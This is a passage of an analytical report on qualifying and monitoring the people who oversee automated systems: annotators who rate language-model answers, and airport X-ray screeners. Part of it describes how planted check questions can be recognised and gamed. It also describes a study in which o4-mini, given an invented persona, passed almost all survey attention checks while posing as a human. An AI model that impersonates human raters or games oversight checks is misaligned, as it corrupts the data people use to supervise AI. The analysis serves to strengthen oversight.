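The Thai recordings also give some support for using agreement as a sign of accuracy. When the researchers kept only clips with high agreement, alpha rose from 0.413 to 0.692 and accuracy from 59.2 to 77.2 per cent. But in 23 per cent of the clips they kept, most annotators heard a different emotion from the one the director had assigned.

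The researchers had to set aside about half of their 27,854 clips to reach that level. Discarding ambiguous recordings may be reasonable for a speech collection, but a developer that discards every language-model answer its annotators disagree on may lose the answers with subtle faults that only a few annotators notice.

### Planted questions during live work

Many projects continue to check annotators after the pretest by planting test questions in their live work. In the Thai project, three of the ten clips in each task were checks. Two had an especially clear emotion, and one was a repeat, included to see whether the annotator would label it the same way twice.

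Annotators had to get more than half of the planted clips right and be consistent on more than half of the repeats. If they failed either check, the platform deleted their labels and the researchers collected replacements where needed. Across six batches, with annotators counted once per batch, 143 out of 1,064 (13 per cent) failed, and all of them had passed the pretest. The failure rate varied between batches from 8 to 26 per cent, so a developer should not assume that later recruits will perform like the first batch.

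Some of the 143 may only have been unlucky. An annotator who completed a single task had to get both planted clips right, since one out of two is not more than half. Someone who can identify 80 per cent of such clips would fail 36 per cent of the time. It would be fairer not to delete anything until an annotator had answered a minimum number of planted questions.

Passing the checks is also only modest evidence of skill. The directors chose planted clips that any attentive listener should recognise, so the checks mainly detected people who were not listening. Ordinary clips could be much harder. Accuracy was 69 per cent for scripted lines that actors delivered with high intensity, but 50 per cent for low-intensity lines. Similarly, if a language-model developer planted an answer that placed Paris in Germany, it would catch annotators who don't read the answers, but not those who read carefully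 and never check a citation.

Annotators can also learn to recognise planted questions. These may be unusually easy, look more polished than the rest, or repeat often because experts have prepared only a few. If an annotator sees 60 planted questions, the maximum in one Thai project, and the employer draws them at random from a stock of 40, nearly half will be ones she has already seen. If ordinary questions rarely repeat, she could soon tell which questions are planted. A clip repeated within a ten-clip task is even easier to spot, and to answer it consistently she only has to remember her previous answer.

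An annotator who has learned to recognise the planted questions can answer them carefully and rush through the others. Her employer would then see a high score and might trust her with more work. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues limited annotators to 30 tasks per project, partly to stop them from memorising the actors' scenes. The limit would also give annotators less time to learn the planted clips, although they can share what they remember.

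A developer can make planted questions harder to recognise by taking them from ordinary work, after experts have settled the right answers, and by retiring each one after a few uses. An expert could also re-rate a small random sample of an annotator's ordinary ratings. If the annotator gets 95 per cent of planted questions right but only 75 per cent of the sample, either the planted questions are too easy or she has learned to spot them.

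A project can use fewer planted questions than the Thai one did. If one question in every 50 is planted, an annotator who rates 200 answers a day would answer 32 planted questions in eight working days. That is slightly more than the 29 needed to certify a 90 per cent catch rate, provided she misses none and the questions are independent.

Planted questions work best for errors that experts can establish beyond dispute, such as a false date or a calculation that doesn't add up. They are much harder to use for testing whether annotators can tell which of two apologies is more tactful. A developer that relies on planted questions may therefore know very little about its annotators' judgement beyond how well they catch factual slips.

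### How often researchers report screening and training

Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for details about annotators in papers from major conferences and a journal in natural language processing, the field that develops language software. They used a language model to extract information on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, after comparing its output with human records for 72 other tasks. Papers reported annotators' expertise for 86.5 per cent of tasks but their training for only 18.7 per cent.

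Researchers reported training for 12.9 per cent of tasks in 2018–2021 and 21.0 per cent in 2022–2025. Among tasks that used crowdworkers, people recruited through online marketplaces, the share with reported screening also rose, from about half to roughly two-thirds. The share of all tasks with reported crowdworker screening fell from 24.3 to 17.9 per cent because researchers used crowdworkers less often.

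Even that figure overstates how common qualification tests are, because the survey counts a minimum approval rate as screening. Zhang and colleagues' unscreened group would count as screened by this standard, although its members barely agreed with each other. On the other hand, the figure may miss researchers who trained or tested annotators without reporting it.

The reporting gap matters most for studies that evaluate model output. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that these studies reported less about their annotators than studies that created datasets did. They counted 380 evaluation tasks in the earlier period and 1,043 in the later one. When a study reports that human judges preferred one model, readers often cannot tell whether those judges had passed any test.

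Good screening and training do not guarantee agreement either. In a 2023 project that the survey cites as an example of thorough reporting, researchers screened 14 annotators with sample questions and trained them to identify online attacks. The three annotators assigned to each comment all agreed only 49.4 per cent of the time. Three coin tosses would all match 25 per cent of the time. The disagreement could reflect poor training or ambiguity in many of the comments.

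Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, built a set of questions for testing AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and screened the people who checked that the questions were sound. Six undergraduates had to score at least 80 per cent on a ten-item test and complete a calibration round, a practice session to align their judgements. Crowdworkers needed a science or engineering degree, a 98 per cent approval rate and at least 80 per cent on a quiz. A candidate who gets 70 per cent of such items right on average would still have a 38 per cent chance of passing the ten-item test.

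The project used people with teaching experience for judgements that needed it. For example, a student solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks whether *x* is 2, and the tutor replies that *x* is 5 and gives the whole derivation. The reply is accurate and clear, but Hazra and colleagues class it as harmful because it leaves the student nothing to work out. An annotator who had passed a mathematics test could easily approve it, because the fault is in the teaching.

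Three language models judged each of the tutors' answers, and the majority verdict counted. Two doctoral students with teaching experience then reviewed a sample of 900 single answers and 300 longer conversations, after the same kind of calibration round. They could mark an answer as safe, unsafe or unsure.

In this arrangement the students oversee both the tutors and the rating models, so they need a different qualification test. It should include answers on which all three models reach the same wrong verdict. If candidates will see the models' verdict in live work, the test should show it to them before they respond, so that the examiner can detect automation bias.

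## Cheating, AI-written answers and retesting in data work

Annotators often take their qualification tests at home, where the examiner cannot see who is answering. A candidate may get the answers from someone who took the test earlier, ask a more skilled friend to take it, or give the questions to a language model. She may also pass honestly and later let another person work under her name. The employer then has a passing score but does not know who is rating its model's answers, or whether a person is rating them.

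### Shared answers and borrowed accounts

Sharing answers helps candidates most when the employer has few questions to draw from. Suppose each candidate gets 10 questions from a stock of 40. Five candidates will, on average, have seen 76 per cent of the stock between them (1 − 0.75^5). If they pool what they remember, a weak candidate who normally catches 60 per cent of errors but has learned those answers will catch about 90 per cent on the test, as many as a strong candidate in the earlier example. With a stock of 400, the five would have seen only 12 per cent of the questions, and the weak candidate would catch about 65 per cent of errors.

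It is hard to measure how often candidates do this, but accounts that look independent may not be. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They recruited some through Mechanical Turk and others through Prolific, a marketplace aimed at academic research. In the basic version of the survey, 40.8 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. They may have been working together, although a shared connection can also be innocent.

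The evidence of a trade in accounts is better. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, undercover reporters answered adverts for accounts on Outlier, an annotation platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier pays according to local wage levels, so someone in Kenya can earn more by working through a Canadian's account and giving the owner a share. One worker said the owner of such an account let him keep half the earnings. A trader asked a reporter posing as a resident of Spain to lend his identity for a new account. The reporters stopped the experiment when Outlier asked for photo identification.

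The investigation does not establish how many annotators work this way. Some of the adverts are scams. The reporters paid one seller $100 and never received an account. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts. There is a similar market for driver and courier accounts, and Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025) describes buyers using it to avoid background checks.

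A skilled stand-in can take the test for someone else, who then does the work. The employer has no test result for the person doing the work, and a later retest may not provide one either, because the stand-in could take that too. AlgorithmWatch documents people offering to work under another person's name, but not anyone taking a qualification test for someone else, so how often this happens is also unknown. The person doing the work may still be competent, since several of the people who contacted the reporters claimed experience in mathematics or science.

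Some annotators may never have faced a serious test. Casilli reports in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* that leaked documents showed Scale AI had hired many people for its "expert" programmes without proper vetting.

### Language models that take the test

Researchers began measuring crowdworkers' use of language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT and summaries written by ChatGPT, then applied it to the workers' 46 summaries. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46 per cent of them, depending on the classifier's threshold.

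They also recorded keystrokes. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests that it rarely mislabelled honest workers' summaries. But the sample was only 46 summaries, and even the lower estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 to 45 per cent. Summarising is also slow for a person and easy for a language model, which makes it unusually tempting to hand over.

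A follow-up on Prolific a month later also put the figure at about a third. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then tested ways to reduce language model use. Asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing them the text as an image that they could not copy, cut estimated use from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 whom the strongest evidence identified as users admitted it.

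By 2025, the rate of suspected AI use in surveys varied widely between marketplaces. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in new text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic survey, they flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They had no independent proof of who had used a language model, and each group had only about 50 people, but neither problem is likely to explain a gap that large.

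On a simple comprehension question, 67 per cent of the flagged participants answered correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. However, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, so the gap may be due more to the marketplace than to AI.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that could complete a survey with no person present. The program gave OpenAI's o4-mini model an invented age, education and income, and told it to answer as that person would. Westwood ran 20 attention checks 300 times each, and the program made 10 errors in the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the program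 always typed 17. Each survey cost about five cents to complete and typically paid $1.50.

To save time, Westwood gave the model the questions directly in most trials, without the part of the program that imitates a person using a website. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a single survey is much easier than keeping an account for months on a marketplace that watches for odd behaviour, and that he withheld his code. Westwood said he had released what was needed to repeat the analysis and held back only the scripts that enter answers into a live survey. The journal that published his study rejected their reply. Two of the five critics have worked for or advised Prolific, which has an interest in the outcome.

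The objection about accounts is good for surveys but weaker for qualification tests, because a candidate already has a genuine account in her own name and needs a program to get her through only one test.

Programs that answer surveys on their own still seem to be rare online. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* (2026), a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, more like those of old-fashioned scripted bots than of language models. Prolific's detector had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys tested, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4 per cent, so most of the flagged responses outside Mechanical Turk might have come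 from people. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate and noted that outsiders cannot check the detector.

None of these studies measured cheating on a qualification test for annotators. Cheating could be more common on those tests, because passing may lead to weeks of paid work rather than a dollar or two. Choosing the better of two answers also leaves less evidence of cheating than writing a summary does.

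Annotators who keep using a language model after the test may produce ratings that look good. In the Prolific follow-up, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40 per cent of the essential terms, compared with 31 per cent for the others, but they were also much more alike. If many annotators consult the same model, their ratings will share its mistakes.

### xAI's tests in September 2025

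On September 12, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the annotators who trained its chatbot Grok, about a third of the team according to The Decoder. Shortly before, it had told annotators to take tests that would determine their future roles. The tests were a form of requalification, since the annotators were already doing live work.

Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reports that annotators had less than 24 hours to finish the tests, which covered safety, coding, science, mathematics and Grok's personality. One test, called "Shitposters and Doomscrollers", asked them to rank posts on X from "Weak" to "Banger", identify spam and supply a screenshot of their own activity on the site. Former workers said this test also had them rate memes that included an image of a sexual assault. In an audio test, annotators had to tell an AI-generated voice from a human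 one.

Two workers told Business Insider they had stayed up all night to finish the tests, and another ran out of time. The layoffs began the day the tests were due. xAI told staff it was cutting most of its generalist annotators and moving the rest into specialist roles. Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025) adds that the company answered a request for comment by pointing to a post about its hiring plans. On September 15 the team's new head, Diego Pasini, promised 10 per cent raises and said there would be no more cuts. Workers said the company laid off more than a hundred people a few hours later.

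None of these reports establishes that test scores decided who lost their jobs. xAI might have scored the tests within hours, or it might have chosen most of the people it laid off beforehand, by job category. The reports also give no scores, pass marks or comparison of Grok's ratings before and after, so they don't show whether xAI kept its better annotators.

The tests' questions on science or coding could identify people able to check Grok's answers in those subjects, and spotting spam is a small act of oversight. Ranking jokes measures whether an annotator shares somebody's sense of humour, which may be relevant to a chatbot's personality but not to whether the annotator notices a false claim. The deadline probably favoured people who happened to be free that night. xAI could have got better evidence by asking experts to re-rate a random sample of each annotator's past work.

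### Who pays for testing and for mistakes

Workers on these platforms can lose pay they have earned when a company decides they have broken its rules. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker who compared and checked answers from two AI models. After the worker had earned about $20 to $30, the company suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing. Outlier responded to accusations of wage theft but did not answer the reporters' specific questions. A petition, *Stop Outlier AI Scale AI from withholding earned wages from contractors*, calls such cases systematic and mentions class actions against Outlier and Scale AI, but these are campaigners' claims.

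Those complaints are about finished tasks, but unpaid tests and training raise a related problem because the employer decides how much unpaid time candidates must give. If a test and its training take three hours and one candidate in four passes, candidates give 12 unpaid hours for every annotator the company gains. The company then has little reason to shorten the test, and good candidates with other offers may give up. Paying for the time need not be expensive, since Zhang and colleagues spent about $43 for each rater who passed.

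### Checking who answered

Identity checks can stop invented people and make it harder for one person to open many accounts. They are weak against an owner who passes the check with her own documents and then hands the account to someone else. Westwood makes the same point about surveys and also warns about privacy. Outlier says every contributor must pass identity verification, yet AlgorithmWatch's contacts described working on other people's Outlier accounts. One said the company had blocked 40 of his accounts, so its later fraud checks probably catch some of these accounts.

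Location checks can exclude honest people. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes confirming that participants are in the location listed on their account and are not hiding where they are. An annotator who is travelling, or who hides her location for privacy, could fail such a check.

Simple technical barriers have had mixed results. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that two checkpoints where participants had to prove they were human stopped only 0.2 per cent of participants. Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, but estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used AI. In the same study, 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

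Employers can also look for AI-written text, but they will accuse some innocent people. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (2026), 64 per cent of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers cited the writing style, which could also count against people who write formally. Suppose 8 per cent of 1,000 annotators use a language model, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 72 annotators who used a model and 46 who did not, so 39 per cent of the accused will be innocent. If only 1 per cent use a model, 85 per cent of the accused will be innocent.

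A supervised exam deals with stand-ins and language models more directly, because an examiner can check the candidate's face against her documents and watch her work. Westwood considers software that takes over the screen during a survey, but thinks it is impractical because so many people answer on their phones. It would be more practical for annotators who work on computers, but he did not test it, and it could shut out people who depend on assistive software or have no private room.

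In an oral follow-up, an examiner asks the annotator to explain some of her ratings. Someone who copied the answers may struggle to say why one response was better than another. A good annotator who is nervous or speaking a second language may struggle too, so the examiner should score the reasons and ignore the fluency. xAI's managers held one-to-one meetings to review some annotators' work, but Business Insider does not report what the managers learned.

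Retesting people who have passed means everyone has to pass twice, unlike letting people who failed try again. The earlier example had 40 strong and 60 weak candidates and a pass mark of 80 per cent. Suppose 12 of the weak ones secretly use a language model that catches 95 per cent of planted errors, but later do the live work without it.

| Screening | False passes if nobody cheats | False passes if 12 weak candidates cheat |
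|---|---|---|
| One test with 10 errors | 21% | 35% |
| One test with 20 errors | 7% | 27% |
| 10 errors, then an unsupervised retest | 5% | 27% |
| 10 errors, then a supervised retest | 5% | 9% |

A longer test is almost as good as a retest if nobody cheats. When annotators cheat by using the language model, only supervision makes a large difference, because the model also passes the longer test and the unsupervised retest. The supervised retest would also remove two or three of the 37 strong annotators by chance, so a company should not treat failing it as proof of cheating. If the company cannot retest everyone, it could choose people at random rather than by whether their writing or location looks suspicious.

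## Airport X-ray screeners and hidden test images

A data company may plant a few dozen test questions in an annotator's work, while the average X-ray screener at one European airport saw about 345 artificial threats every six months, mixed in with passengers' bags. Airports also send people through checkpoints with real prohibited items to see whether screeners find them. Researchers can use both sets of results to study how well an aptitude test predicts live work, and whether people who catch artificial threats also catch real ones.

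An airport screener looks at the X-ray image of a bag and decides whether it may contain a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. If she rejects the bag, a colleague examines it more closely. Some machines also mark areas that might contain explosives, and the screener has to judge whether the machine is right, which makes her an overseer of an automated system.

### From applicant to certified screener

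Employers in the European Union follow *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), whose current version dates from March 22, 2026. They check an applicant's identity, criminal record and employment history, and must assess her abilities and aptitudes during recruitment and before any probation ends. The responsible authority, or someone acting for it, certifies that she has completed her training and can do the job.

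Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that screeners who catch too few artificial threats during live work often have to retrain and recertify before they return to the X-ray machine. An employer that retests only on fixed dates could leave such people at work for months before their next test.

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) handles airport screening. *Human Factors Engineering at the Transportation Security Administration* describes how psychologists work out what a job such as image analysis requires and match sets of aptitude tests to it. Research summarised by RTI International, a research institute, linked better performance by American screeners to a larger visual working memory (the ability to hold images in mind briefly) and to traits such as conscientiousness.

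RTI also advised the TSA to evaluate its training with data from live work. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2020 that the TSA tracked completed training in a database but had not documented how it monitored compliance. The TSA also did not look for airports that failed to comply year after year.

### The X-ray Object Recognition Test

Training can teach a screener what prohibited items look like in an X-ray image. But she also has to recognise them when the bag is full, other objects cover them, or they lie at an odd angle. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006), in *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT*, argue that training only partly improves this ability, so employers should look for it in applicants.

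The X-ray Object Recognition Test (ORT) uses only guns and knives, because people without training know what these look like. All images are in black and white, so experienced screeners gain no advantage from knowing the machine's colour code. Each of the 8 guns and 8 knives appears from an easy and a difficult angle, in simple and crowded bags, and with little or much covering it. This gives 128 images with a weapon, and the test adds the same 128 bags without one, for a total of 256 images. Candidates see each image for four seconds, decide whether the bag is OK, and rate their confidence.

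The score, *A′*, combines the share of weapons a candidate finds, *H*, with the share of harmless bags the candidate rejects, *F*. When *H* is at least as high as *F*, the standard formula is *A′* = 1/2 + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*)/(4*H*(1 − *F*)). A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A candidate who finds 80 per cent of the weapons and rejects 20 per cent of the harmless bags scores 0.88. Another who finds 95 per cent of the weapons but rejects 45 per cent of the harmless bags scores slightly lower, at 0.86.

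### Screeners hired with and without the test

Hardmeier and colleagues compared 101 screeners whose employer had used the ORT to select them with 453 screeners hired under an older procedure. Both procedures included a colour-blindness test, an English test and an interview. The ORT group had about a year's experience when both groups took the Prohibited Items Test, a computer test that covers explosives, chemicals and other items as well as guns and blades.

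The newer group scored significantly higher. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, with the hiring method accounting for 28 per cent of the variation in scores. But the newer screeners were 35 years old on average, and the others were 49. After the researchers adjusted for age and experience, the hiring method accounted for only 7 per cent of the remaining variation.

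The adjustment is shaky because everyone in the older group had worked for at least two years, so the researchers had hardly anyone with equal experience to compare across the groups. The analysis also did not adjust for sex, although about 70 per cent of the newer group were men, against 31 per cent of the older one.

The later measure was also not fully independent of the selection test. It used other images and many other items, but candidates again sat at a computer, judged whether bags were OK and rated their confidence. Among the 453 older staff, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.61. People who are good at this kind of test would do well on both, whether or not they stayed alert at a checkpoint. A comparison of how well the two groups detected artificial threats during live work had only just begun in 2006.

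CASRA, a Zurich research centre that markets the ORT and with which Schwaninger is affiliated, says in its newsletter that screeners selected with the test perform better on the job (CASRA, 2020). Its datasheet advertises detection performance 20 per cent higher (CASRA, 2019). But the 2006 comparison supports only a claim about scores on a computer test, not about performance on the job.

Hardmeier and colleagues provide better evidence about live work. They compared 86 working screeners' ORT scores with their results on artificial threats over 17 months. The correlation was 0.41, a little above the average of 0.33 that Sackett and colleagues found for work samples, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. At 0.41, a screener in the top half on the test has a 63 per cent chance of being in the top half at work.

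The Prohibited Items Test correlated at 0.54 with live results. It may predict better because it resembles the work more closely, with colour images and a wide range of items. It would be unfair to untrained applicants, so it is more useful for certification than for hiring. A multiple-choice questionnaire on airport rules correlated at less than 0.3 with each of the image tests, which is a reason not to replace a practical exam with a written one.

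### How airports score hidden threats

Threat image projection (TIP) is an X-ray machine function that tests screeners during their normal work. For cabin baggage, the software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb at a random position in the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button in time, the system records a hit and shows a message that the threat was artificial. She then inspects the bag again with the threat removed from the image. If she does not press the button, the system records a miss and notifies her.

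A screener's hit rate is the number of artificial threats she caught divided by the number she was shown. Buser and colleagues studied almost 1.2 million showings to 728 screeners over four years to find out how many are needed to score an individual reliably. They split each screener's showings into random halves and measured how closely the two hit rates agreed across screeners. The result is the score's reliability, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than luck.

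If a set of images has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as large has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The airport's data fitted this formula well.

| Reliability | Images needed, first six months | Images needed, last six months | Screeners with too few, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. In the last six months of the study, four in five screeners had not seen enough images to meet the 0.8 threshold.

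The requirement rose because the screeners' hit rates rose. As more screeners approached a perfect score, their scores differed less, and luck explained more of the remaining differences. Low reliability can therefore mean that nearly all the screeners are good, or that the images are so easy that even weak screeners score well. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

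These numbers also indicate how long probation should last. At 345 images in six months, a new screener sees about 13 a week. Based on averages for the whole study, she would need 125 images (roughly 9 weeks) for a reliability of 0.7 and 214 images (roughly 16 weeks) for 0.8. A supervisor who judged her after a month would have her results on only about 50 images.

An earlier study, Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), found that some cabin systems produced much less reliable scores. It compared 333 cabin screeners' hit rates on odd and even days, and the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. For 74 screeners of checked bags, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The checked-bag images were harder, so scores varied more between screeners. The software also showed these screeners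 complete images of prepared bags, so a given bomb was equally well hidden every time it appeared.

Complete images also let the airport include harmless bags and count wrong rejections. It can't count them in cabin baggage, because a screener who rejects a bag without an artificial threat may have found a real prohibited item. Hofer and Schwaninger found that such rejections ranged from 0 to 19 per cent of bags across cabin screeners. A screener near the top of that range may have a high hit rate mainly because she rejects so many bags. In a separate paper on measuring detection, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend scores such as *A′* over the hit rate alone, for both certification and TIP.

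### When screeners recognise the test images

A hit rate is also misleading if screeners can tell that a threat is artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at an international airport rated images. They saw visual flaws in 24 per cent of them and an unrealistic scene in 26 per cent, and 34 per cent had at least one of these problems. Because the software chooses positions at random, a gun may appear where no passenger could have packed it.

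Screeners can also remember images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two collections, each with about 1,000 images showing about 250 objects from four angles, and replaced at least 10 per cent of the images each year. The average screener saw about 345 images from each collection in a year. If every object was equally likely to appear, she would have seen about 75 per cent of a collection's objects at least once in that time (1 − (249/250)^345).

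The rise in hit rates over the four years could therefore be due to better detection, familiarity with the images, or both, and Buser and colleagues could not tell which. An airport could try to find out by comparing hit rates on new images with hit rates on old images of similar difficulty.

If almost all the threats a screener sees are artificial, the feedback may also mislead her. She may press the button to report a threat, learn that the image contains no artificial one, and wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

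### Why a test full of threats flatters screeners

Half of the images in the ORT contain a weapon, while the airport in Buser and colleagues' study aimed to show an artificial threat in only 2.9 per cent of bags, and real bombs are far rarer. The rise in misses from 7 to 30 per cent mentioned earlier comes from *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which participants looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When tools were rare, participants also decided much sooner that none was there.

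In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the comparison with realistic baggage images. Participants missed 20 per cent of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 46 per cent when 2 per cent of the bags did.

If a certification test has 80 threats among 160 bags and a pass mark of 75 per cent, a screener who catches 80 per cent of threats under those conditions has about a 90 per cent chance of passing. If her rate falls to 54 per cent in live work, as in the 2007 experiment, she will miss almost half the threats while still certified. The 2007 participants were not professional screeners, however, so the fall at a real checkpoint could be smaller.

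Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners and found that trained people also miss rare targets (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). The screeners searched five sets of bags, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common and the screeners detected them better. The improvement carried over to the fifth set, although practice may explain part of it.

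Screeners who don't expect to find a threat demand stronger evidence before they raise an alarm, and they also search less thoroughly. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Telling screeners to reject anything doubtful may therefore achieve little, because they have to look at an object before they can doubt it.

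Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection rose only when the group inserted short bursts of images with many targets and feedback into long stretches with few targets and no feedback. The bursts also led people to flag more harmless images as targets. An airport could start each shift with such a burst on a simulator, if it accepted more unnecessary bag searches.

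TIP, as airports use it, is a weaker version of this remedy. The 2.9 per cent rate is close to the 2 per cent rate at which participants in the 2007 study missed nearly half of the targets, but the airport's screeners caught around 90 per cent of artificial threats. Training may help them detect rare threats, but the artificial images may also be easier to detect than real threats. An airport needs tests with real objects to find out.

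### What covert tests add

Buser and colleagues also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited items in their bags past the X-ray screeners. The screeners, who had qualified under the EU's rules, found 79 per cent of the items.

Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the TIP hit rate multiplied the odds of finding the item by about 1.5. Under one set of conditions, the published model gives an average screener an 82 per cent chance of finding a gun, compared with 87 per cent for a screener one standard deviation above average and 76 per cent for a screener one standard deviation below. TIP scores are therefore relevant to how well screeners detect real threats. But hit rates were higher on TIP than in the covert tests, so an airport should not assume that a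 screener who scores 90 per cent on TIP will find 90 per cent of real threats. Buser and colleagues add that an earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

The difficulty of the covert test mattered far more than the screener's TIP score. In the same model, the average screener's chance of finding the gun falls from 82 per cent on the easiest tests to 61 per cent on moderate tests and 35 per cent on the hardest. Hindsight may explain some of this fall, because the airport's staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after they knew the result. Even so, an airport could raise or lower its overall detection rate considerably by changing how its auditors pack the test bags.

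That makes high failure rates hard to interpret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners, but does not report the number of tests or how well the items were hidden. Covert tests can also cover manual searches and pat-downs, so a failed test is not always the X-ray screener's mistake.

Covert tests are no better at judging individuals. The European airport had about 2.5 results per screener over four years. Someone who finds only 60 per cent of items has a 36 per cent chance of passing two tests in a row. The tests also do not record false alarms, and the results do not show whether a screener failed to recognise an item or never looked at it. They also do not show how much certification helped, because the airport did not test uncertified people.

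### Screeners who work with automated detection

An explosives detection system draws a frame around anything in the image that might be explosive. At some airports the screener then decides whether the alarm is right. She can ignore a correct alarm, trust the system when it has missed a bomb, or concentrate on the frame and miss a weapon elsewhere in the bag.

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an experiment in which 122 screeners did a simulated task with detection systems of varying quality. The systems helped most with threats that screeners found difficult to detect unaided. But frequent false alarms led to what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. When a system flagged 20 per cent of harmless bags and only 30 per cent of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of its correct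 alarms for hard-to-detect threats.

Alarms in real screening are much less likely to be correct than those in the experiment. If one bag in a million contains a bomb, and a machine flags 75 per cent of bombs and 7 per cent of harmless bags, it will raise about 93,000 false alarms for every bomb it finds. Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions on how to respond to a system's alarms whenever fewer than half of them are correct. On these figures, that would be the case at any airport.

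A later experiment, reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), varied which bags drew false alarms. Certified screeners judged 534 bags, of which 64 contained bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. A simulated decision support system correctly marked 48 of the bombs, missed 16 and raised 32 false alarms. For one group of screeners, the false alarms were all on harmless bags. For another, they were on bags that contained a gun or knife outside the marked area. A third group had a mixture.

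Together with the system, the screeners found between 90 and 93 per cent of bombs, depending on the group. To reach that total, they must have found at least 60 per cent of the bombs that the system missed, even if they accepted every correct alarm. They did better than the radiologists who were given misleading suggestions, perhaps because only 60 per cent of the system's alarms were correct, so the screeners had little reason to rely on it.

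Screeners who received misplaced alarms, which marked the wrong part of a bag containing a knife, detected about 8 percentage points fewer knives than screeners whose wrong alarms were all on harmless bags. In the group where every wrong alarm was misplaced, only half of the knife bags had one. If the loss occurred only in those bags, it was about twice as large there. Screeners may stop searching once they have checked the marked area. Huegli and colleagues expect a larger effect in live work, where threats are much rarer than the 24 per cent in their experiment.

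The groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the system, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem. A qualification test for screeners who use such a system should include bags in which the machine marks a harmless object and misses a knife beside it. Neither the ORT nor the Prohibited Items Test includes machine alarms.

Huegli and colleagues excluded 7 of the 112 participants from their analysis for unusually low detection rates. This is a common way to keep a few extreme scores from distorting the comparison of alarms. For an airport, though, those seven certified screeners may be the most important result, because some of them could be false passes. Their TIP records might be enough to tell, though a single session is not.

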